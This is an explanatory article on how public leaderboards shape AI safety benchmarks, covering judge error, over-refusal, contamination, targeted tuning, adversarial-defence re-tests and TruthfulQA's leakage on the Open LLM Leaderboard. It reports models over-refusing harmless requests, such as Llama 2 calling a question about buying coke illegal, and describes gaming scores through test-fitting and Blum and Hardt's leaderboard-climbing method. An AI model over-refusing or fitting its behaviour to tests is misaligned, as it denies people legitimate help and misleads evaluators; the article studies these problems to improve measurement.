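# What competitive leaderboards do to AI safety benchmarks over time

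## How safety leaderboards work and how their scores can lose meaning

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how safely an AI model behaves, such as whether it declines to help with a crime or answers truthfully when a popular belief is false. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more of these tests. The earliest leaderboards, in the 2010s, compared defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Most current ones compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

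The scores matter outside research. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critiques of AI testing in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They note that companies use benchmark results to market new models and that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks when it classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Developers therefore have good reason to raise their scores. Whether this effort makes their models safer or mainly better at the test depends on how the scores are produced.

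### From prompts to ranks

A benchmark starts with a set of items. For a chatbot these are mostly prompts, the messages a user might type. A judge then decides whether each response is acceptable. The judge may be a human reader, a program that searches for phrases of apology, or a second language model with written instructions. Last comes a scoring rule, usually a plain average. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, write it as

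s(m; D) = (1/|D|) × Σ Eval(m, x),

where m is the model, D the set of prompts, and Eval(m, x) equals 1 if the model's response to prompt x is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The leaderboard sorts the models by s.

Safety leaderboards often use two scores. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so higher is safer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything that would help a criminal.

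Both depend heavily on the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two systems each give unsafe responses to exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each system. On average, the judge still reports an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, so a leaderboard would show a 14-point gap between two equally unsafe systems. The gap arises because the judge wrongly flags more safe responses from the first system and misses more unsafe ones from the second.

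A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reproduces the refusal rates of twenty models on a benchmark called AIR 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first with 84.7% and Claude 3 Opus second with 84.4%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. Further down, the smaller of two Llama 3 models ranks one place above the larger, but the gap is 6.3 points (70.9% against 64.6%).

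The average also doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Claude 3 Sonnet refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (82.6%) and requests about violence and extremism (84.7%). Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by the category's share of the queries in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, and got roughly 10 failures per thousand queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence and extremism. They offer these as rough magnitudes because WildChat's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is large enough for rough estimates to show it.

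Researchers compare two leaderboards using rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. It runs from -1 (one ordering reverses the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of model pairs in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if two lists differ only in swapping the top two models, tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's correlation, the other common version, is based on the size of each model's difference in rank between the two lists.

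Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. A precise scoring rule can still lack it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a judge that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", a clear rule that has nothing to do with safety. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Rank correlation is one way to examine construct validity, because two tests that both measure refusal should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of refusal often agreed only weakly with each other and sometimes ranked models in opposing orders, as did tests of bias. They do not conclude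 from this that the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several sides that vary independently.

### How safety tests differ from capability tests

A model can get a perfect score on a refusal test by giving the same apology to every prompt, whereas on a mathematics test it has to work out the answer to each problem. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a model that refuses everything "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and they built *XSTest* to detect this tendency. The test contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

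This fault is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to over-refuse more too. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused toxic prompts and how often it refused safe ones. Desai and colleagues later found the same strong trade-off across a larger set of benchmarks. So a developer can move a model up a ranking based on refusals alone by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and the score would not distinguish this from better judgement about which requests are dangerous.

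The labels are also less secure than the answers to arithmetic problems, because "harmful" is a judgement about values and circumstances. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Just 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the scale. The rest rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model loses marks for answering such prompts, even though it may have done nothing wrong.

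Unlike a maths problem, a person who wants dangerous help will adapt to a model's refusal by rephrasing the request, spreading it over several messages or asking again. Deniz and colleagues point out that a paraphrase or a fictional frame can keep the harmful intent while changing the model's response. Most benchmarks don't capture this kind of adaptation. In Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks, 89% use fixed data, 68% test a single exchange with no follow-up, and 81% cover only predefined, known risks. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass rate. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but a few coding errors would not change the finding that most benchmarks are fixed tests of known risks.

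### Four ways a score can lose meaning

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart statistically. Rank at the top of the list is then a matter of chance, though the models may differ as much as before in how they handle a request that the test omits. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated, using an index that compares the spread of the leading scores with their margin of error.

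Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where researchers publish their tests. The model then scores higher by recalling test items, without getting any better at handling unfamiliar ones. Eriksson and colleagues recount that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming contest problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. On a refusal test, contamination leaks the exact wording of the requests, since the right answer was never a secret.

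Targeted tuning means training or adjusting a system to do well on a particular named test. The model then refuses the test's requests and probably similar ones, but its response may hardly change when the same intent is expressed in other words. Targeted tuning is hard to separate from ordinary safety training because every developer has to train on some set of examples. The important difference is how far the effect extends beyond those examples.

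In selective reporting, a developer leaves the model unchanged but publishes only some of its scores, usually the favourable ones. The developer may leave out a test that went badly, or try many variants in private and announce the best. Readers then see a higher score than the full results would support, and they can seldom check it. Only four of the 24 language-model benchmarks in a study that Eriksson and colleagues cite came with scripts for replicating the results.

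People often put all of this under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once policymakers use them for control. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Eriksson and colleagues credit to Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article "Improving ratings" was about audits of British universities. The law fits targeted tuning best, but it also fits selective reporting, since in both cases somebody acts on the number because it has become the goal. Only deliberate contamination falls under the law. Saturation can happen without it, since the models may simply have improved.

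### A worked example

Suppose a developer tunes a model against a benchmark of 200 published harmful prompts. An outside group writes 200 new prompts of the same kind, keeps them private, and tests the model on them before and after the tuning.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, published prompts | 90% | 98% | +8 points |
| Refusal rate, new prompts | 84% | 86% | +2 points |
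| Generalisation gap | 6 points | 12 points | +6 points |

The generalisation gap is the score on the published items minus the score on new items of the same kind. Here the tuning doubles it, because only 2 of the 8 points gained on the published items carry over to the new ones. The number of prompts the model fails to refuse falls by four-fifths on the published list, from 20 to 4, but only from 32 to 28 on the new prompts.

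The gap of 6 points at the outset proves little by itself, because the new prompts might just be harder. That explanation cannot account for the growth, as neither set of prompts changed between the two tests. Chance might, however. For two scores p and q, each an average over n items, the standard error of their difference is approximately

√[p(1 - p)/n + q(1 - q)/n],

a formula that Akhtar and colleagues also use, with an adjustment for the size of the test. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. The published gain of 8 points has a margin of about 4.6, so it is probably real. The gain of 2 points on the new prompts has a margin of 7 and could easily be nothing. But the widening of the gap, 6 points, has a margin of about 8.4, so even this rather damning table would not settle the charge of fitting the test. With 800 prompts in each set the margin would halve and the same figures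 would be convincing. (The calculation treats the four results as independent; comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would usually narrow the margins.)

### The case for leaderboards

Public scores still have advantages over private claims of safety. Without a shared test, each developer chooses its own prompts and judge, and two companies can both report a 95% refusal rate after measuring different things. A common benchmark at least gives every model the same questions. It is also cheap enough to run repeatedly during development, so it can expose a weakness before release. And a public ranking gives companies that already compete on speed and skill a reason to compete on safety.

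Outside testing can change products. After Röttger and colleagues publicised Llama 2's over-refusal in an early draft, Meta responded to them and other critics by dropping the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts with those instructions and 14% without them. Mistral, after being shown its model's unsafe answers, soon added a notice that the model was unmoderated and offered a version with safety instructions. Both companies were responding to published or shared test results rather than to a place in a ranking, so these cases are more direct evidence for the effect of scrutiny than for that of competition.

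Akhtar and colleagues observe that saturation can also be good news, because scores near the ceiling of a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task. XSTest is a plausible example. By 2024 a newer Meta model, Llama 3 70B, answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 harmless questions properly. When Cui and colleagues tested models on a much larger set of new prompts, newer models generally refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors, so the improvement wasn't limited to XSTest's published questions. But later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer toxic prompts as well as fewer safe ones.

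## Reused test sets and rankings of defences before language models, 2013 to 2021

Before chatbots, machine-learning researchers mostly ranked classifiers of pictures or other records. They trained a classifier on one set of labelled examples and scored it on another, the test set, which they kept out of training. The score is reliable if nobody consults the test set while designing the classifier. The difference between the error on N test items and the error on all items of that kind then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the typical test set at ten thousand items or more, so the difference is roughly one percentage point or less.

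Leaderboards undermine that condition. Entrants see a score, change the classifier and enter again, so later classifiers depend on the test set even if no test item enters the training data. Researchers call it adaptive overfitting when these repeated changes fit a classifier to the particular items in the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because choosing the entry with the lowest test error leads to an underestimate of its error on new data.

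### Climbing a leaderboard without learning anything

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how far an entrant can climb a leaderboard using only the scores its submissions receive. Their example was Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests for prize money. Kaggle gives entrants the test items without the labels, and each submission is a list of guessed labels. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each team's best score on one part of the test set. Kaggle reserves the rest for a private ranking, which decides the winner.

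Suppose each label is yes or no and the public leaderboard uses n items. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed like this:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability two thirds, the final list beats 50% on the public leaderboard by an amount of order √(k/n).

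The square root comes from adding up small advantages in a vote. With n = 4,000, a random list gets 2,000 answers right on average, give or take about 32. The lists that survive the second step average about 2,025, so each of their answers has about a 50.6% chance of being right. Roughly k/2 such lists vote on every item. The expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only with √k, so the ratio of lead to variation grows with √k. Each vote's advantage is of order 1/√n, and multiplying this by √k gives √(k/n). A rough calculation puts the final score near 56% after 250 submissions and near 61% after 1,000. Quadrupling the submissions doubles the false gain, but the same list would still score 50% on fresh items.

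Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the public leaderboard score. Under Kaggle's rules at the time, which gave scores to five decimal places, the gap between the public score and true accuracy grew with more submissions. On the other 8,000 labels, the final list of predictions did no better than random guessing.

Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what entrants can learn from a score. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

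1. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its error on the test set in private.
3. If that error is below the best one on display by more than η, the organiser displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
4. If not, the organiser displays the old best again.

Most random lists now tell the entrant only that they weren't a clear improvement. And since an error rate lies between 0 and 1, the display can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin and with high probability, the displayed best differs from the true error of the best submission so far by at most a constant multiple of

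(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Going from 40 to 4,000 submissions on 4,000 items multiplies √(k/n) by ten but this expression by only about 1.1. However, the expression is still about 0.16 for 4,000 submissions, before applying the unspecified constant. So the theorem guarantees that the error grows slowly but not that it is small on a test of this size, although it was small in the simulation.

Blum and Hardt also reran the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that calculates its margin from the variation in the data. In the top ten, only a few entries between fifth and eighth place swapped positions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that, of those ten, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

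An entrant can get around the method by opening several accounts and collecting feedback through each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error within a given limit.

Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary competition might do less harm than their attack, because researchers who only check whether a new entry scores well above the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. Two large studies in 2019 examined whether researchers really behave that way.

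### New test sets for old benchmarks

For almost ten years researchers had competed on the same pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, with 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources, the Tiny Images archive for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and repeated the original selection process as closely as they could. Two graduate students did the labelling that students had done for the first CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on the same crowdsourcing site as the original project and gave them the same instructions. The team then tested models from a decade of research on both the old and new pictures.

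Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By one common measure, the loss on ImageNet cancelled about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely moved, as a selection from their results shows:

| Benchmark | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
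| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The gap could come from chance, adaptive overfitting or harder new pictures. Chance can't explain it, because the margin of error on the new sets was only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the most accurate models tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on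 the new ImageNet set. The team could also reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

This is good evidence against overfitting that grows with each generation of models. It is weaker evidence against overfitting that inflated every score by a similar amount, because harder pictures would have much the same effect on the results. Kaggle's records avoid this problem because Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into public and private parts, so neither should be harder. Entrants also get no feedback on the private part until the contest ends. If they had fitted their submissions to the public part, public scores would be higher than private ones.

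Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely overall. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public scores were about a point too high in one large contest and about a point too low in another. Using a stricter statistical test, they found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. The test wrongly treats submissions as independent, but some adaptive overfitting probably did occur. It rarely exceeded one percentage point.

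The few contests with big gaps had obvious defects. One had a public test set of 90 items. Another, as Roelofs and colleagues explain, took all its test data from the brain recordings of seven people and didn't split them at random.

Both results contradicted what researchers expected, and the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recalls its authors' surprise. Results are more mixed for automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harm of this kind in about 60% of tuning runs and some in the rest. It also cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse gets harder as the number of categories rises. That may have helped ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, whereas Blum and Hardt's attack assumes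 two.

Kaggle's entrants also had little reason to attempt that attack. The private ranking decided the prizes, so a false gain on the public leaderboard earned no money, and Kaggle limited how often a team could submit. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, but contests that had such limits can't show what would happen without them. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are better evidence. Researchers there had no private ranking and could gain much prestige from the public score, but the order of the models still held.

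### Defences that failed on re-examination

In 2013 researchers reported that deliberate changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture it would otherwise get right. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, prompted a long series of proposed defences. The published scores of these defences held up much worse than the rankings on ordinary photographs.

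The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration within agreed limits. Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers run attacks, which search for an alteration that causes a wrong label, and count the pictures for which the search fails. The resulting figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

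Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed protection even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences worked by disrupting the gradient, the mathematical signal that standard attacks follow, so those attacks missed harmful alterations that still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, stayed within the limits that each paper had set, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

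One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the claims in its paper. So a reader in early 2018 who ranked the nine papers by the protection they claimed could easily have put useless defences above one that worked.

The failures were partly due to the standard test itself. Athalye and colleagues observed that once certain attacks became the normal way to evaluate defences, new defences appeared that seemed to resist them. This can happen even when researchers are honest. If they try many ideas and publish the ones that survive the usual attacks, they will publish some that only make those attacks fail, along with some that make the classifier more robust.

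Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Almost none included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all had been published with adaptive tests. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

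Tramèr and colleagues beat all thirteen defences they studied, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, because they chose defences to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates. They did report on every defence they had chosen, so they didn't pick the failures afterwards. They also needed no new techniques. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which makes them hard to use in a leaderboard that has to treat every entry alike.

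Several of these defences had reported results on CIFAR-10, the benchmark whose ranking held up when Recht and colleagues tested models on new pictures. Those pictures came from the same source as the old ones, and nobody had chosen them to defeat a particular model. The re-examinations of the defences could reuse the same pictures because they changed the attack instead. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a sample of pictures gives a fair estimate of it for other pictures from the same source. Robust accuracy depends on the worst alteration of each picture, and a defence's results against past attacks provide no margin of error for an attack that nobody has tried yet. Robust accuracy could therefore fall much further. The largest drop on the new CIFAR-10 pictures was 15 points, while k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, fell from a reported 52.4% to 7.4%. Defences for language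 models would later fail in the same way under adaptive testing.

### RobustBench and its standard opponent

Contests in 2017 and 2018 identified the best defences only as of their deadlines. The website RobustML collected claims about defences together with outside re-tests, but volunteers submitted too few of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) later set up a permanent leaderboard that standardises the attack used to test defences as far as possible, while allowing for a stronger one.

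All entries in a given ranking share the same threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and may do. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The maintainers run a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack themselves, so they don't depend on the figures in the papers. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed on. Three use the inner workings of the model, and the fourth uses only its outputs. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack with 49 tests of published defences. In all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30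 in 8.

AutoAttack can't adapt to each defence, so RobustBench excludes three kinds that tend to mislead standard attacks: classifiers that give the attack no usable signal, classifiers that behave randomly, and classifiers that run a search while labelling a picture. Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the ranking, but they preferred a reliable comparison of fewer defences to an open one with inflated scores.

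Anyone may submit a stronger re-test, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy so far next to the AutoAttack figure. A warning appears when the AutoAttack attack that uses only the model's outputs lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three. An attacker with less information shouldn't do better, so this suggests that something is blocking the other attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the defence k-Winners-Take-All. AutoAttack had already cut the defence's reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, and repeating the outputs-only attack from 30 starting points lowered it to 7.4%.

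The top score on CIFAR-10 rose steadily for several years. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, includes a later ranking, from which one can reconstruct the climb:

| Year of the defence | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

Much of this looks like real progress on the property that RobustBench measures. An extra attack lowered the leading score of 2021 by only 0.02 points, from 66.58% to 66.56%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that heavier automatic tests beat AutoAttack, but mostly by reducing the scores of some models by a small fraction. Croce and colleagues also measured robust accuracy on other collections of pictures, including Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 set, and found that models that did better on the original pictures also did better on these.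 The best entries in their study all used refined versions of adversarial training, the method that had survived in 2018. Later leaders used larger networks and added millions of artificial training pictures.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of some entries. The clearest case is a 2021 defence that added a component to the model then leading the ranking. According to the leaderboard, it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, nearly five points more than the original model. But when testers prepared attacks on the original model and used them against the defence, its score fell to 64.20%, below the original's. Two 2024 entries of MeanSparse, a method for making trained models more robust, also rank below plain models of the same design (73.10% against 73.71%, and 68.94% against 71.07%). A new component can disrupt an attack by accident, so these results don't show that anyone set out to fit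 AutoAttack. These cases are a reason to rank entries by their lowest known score, though an entry that nobody has re-tested keeps its AutoAttack score.

It is harder to judge how safe a highly ranked defence would be in use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard limit on alterations, 8 out of 255, is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because even simple detectors can spot the altered pictures almost perfectly. That is a fair objection to the test's realism but a weak argument for relying on detectors, since Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented several detector-based defences by targeting the detector as well. The limit may also be too narrow. *Auto-ART* (2026) assessed ten leading entries under several kinds of limit and found that the worst case opened an average gap of 23.5 points.

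Robustness to deliberate changes doesn't always carry over to natural ones. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, a standard classifier labelled 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models labelled between 22% and 39% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage. Croce and colleagues warned that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. Some later leaderboards would instead score a system by how much it costs an attacker to break it.

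Activity on RobustBench has since faded. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking in July 2026, none of them published after 2024. The ranking isn't saturated, since the best model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures. Researchers still rely on it. *Auto-ART* used its top ten models as of March 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

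## Training towards a published test, 2021 to 2026

Researchers who competed on ImageNet kept its test pictures out of training, so they could fit their models to those pictures only indirectly, by watching the scores. Developers of language models find it harder to keep test questions out of training. They train on text from the web and then on shared collections of prompts and answers, whose compilers often borrow prompts from older datasets, so a test question can reach a model without any of its developers intending it. Developers can also train towards a test on purpose, and the scores may look much the same. The history of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, shows how hard it is to distinguish accidental exposure from deliberate training.

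### A test written against GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false statement that a model produces because such statements are likely in its training text. Larger models repeated more misconceptions, which might be expected because they learn that text better. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

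Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 several times and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3's low score was therefore partly a result of how the questions were chosen, and later models weren't at the same disadvantage.

GPT-3 was still the best model in the main comparison. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, it gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The human figure was 94%, but it came from a single participant, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the participant. The second measure matters because a test of truth alone has the same weakness as refusal tests. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave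 this reply would score 100%.

Lin and colleagues also asked another outside researcher to check 100 questions, who disagreed with their choice of true answer on 7%. They suspected that some of the disagreements were the checker's mistakes. If they weren't, a model scoring in the high nineties would partly be matching the test writers' opinions.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that had not trained on its questions or been shown any of them as examples in a prompt. They suspected that if a model had seen examples, its score would overstate its truthfulness in real use. But they published the questions and answers, and nobody could enforce the condition.

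### A column on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download. Developers often chose prompts that suited their own model and published scores without code, so Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order. The leaderboard had more than two million visitors in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

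The Open LLM Leaderboard began with four tests: TruthfulQA, in its multiple-choice form, and three that covered knowledge and common sense. In *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, the maintainer clefourrier (2023) announced that three more tests had been added and that staff had re-run over 2,000 models. The ranking used a plain average of the seven scores, so seven extra points on TruthfulQA raised a model's overall score by one point. That could move a model up the ranking when neighbouring models differed by fractions of a point.

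Many entrants were existing models trained further on a shared dataset. One popular dataset, UltraFeedback, contained prompts, several model-written answers to each, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. Its compilers searched it for 13-word strings that also appeared in three test sets, and removed 48 examples. *UltraFeedback* (2023) says they did not thoroughly check other benchmarks because there were so many, and advises users to do so before training. UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA's questions, and TruthfulQA was not one of the three test sets.

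The maintainers learned of this when natolambert named two affected models in the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*: Zephyr, from Hugging Face's own staff, and a model that the Allen Institute for AI was then building. A maintainer asked for a list of all affected models, with sources, and the thread was later closed "for inactivity".

The developers who responded were fairly open about the problem. Argilla, a data company that had trained a model called Notus on UltraFeedback, said it hadn't known at the time that the dataset contained TruthfulQA questions. It warned that the published scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate, and promised to remove the questions from future training data. An Allen Institute developer wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that Zephyr and the institute's Tulu 2 were contaminated on TruthfulQA and had some of the best scores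 in their class. None of this suggests an attempt to game the ranking. The dataset's compilers had warned about overlap in general, and several teams had failed to check for it.

Notus and Zephyr had both trained on TruthfulQA questions, so contamination made little difference to their order. Notus led by 0.74 points on the seven-test average, and leaving out TruthfulQA would widen its lead to about 1.4 points. Any unfair advantage the two models had was over models that had not trained on the questions.

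### Did the leaked questions raise scores?

Training on test questions doesn't always improve the score, and UltraFeedback held the questions with newly written answers instead of the official ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) allows a rough check, because it reports what happened when the same starting model trained on different parts of the dataset:

| Training data added to Tulu 2 | Examples | Truthfulness score |
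|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 |
| FalseQA prompts only | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| Flan V2 prompts only | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 |

Training on the full dataset raised the score by 12.7 points, but training on only the 811 leaked questions did not raise it. Prompts from other sources helped more. Most of the gain therefore probably came from general training in giving answers that GPT-4 rated highly, and only some, if any, from having seen the test. This isn't conclusive, because 811 examples may be too few to change a model's behaviour by themselves but could still help as part of a larger set. A better test would train on everything except those 811.

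*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tests methods that adjust a model's answers as it generates them, initially found a larger effect. Training on TruthfulQA data that overlapped with 27% of the test produced a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 for training on other data. But in a second experiment, the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points, while similar questions from outside the test produced a gain of 1.0. The study presents the second experiment as evidence that overlap does harm, but the differences are too small to support that. Even with all 817 questions, it could reliably detect only effects of 4.8 points or more.

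The same limit applies to anyone comparing models on TruthfulQA. One method in the study, in which the model criticises its own answer, seemed to gain 12 points on a sample of 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full test.

### The leaderboard drops its truthfulness test

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The maintainers gave three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on some tests. Some newer models showed signs of having trained on test questions or close copies of them. This applied particularly to TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), which were in some fine-tuning datasets. Several tests also contained errors.

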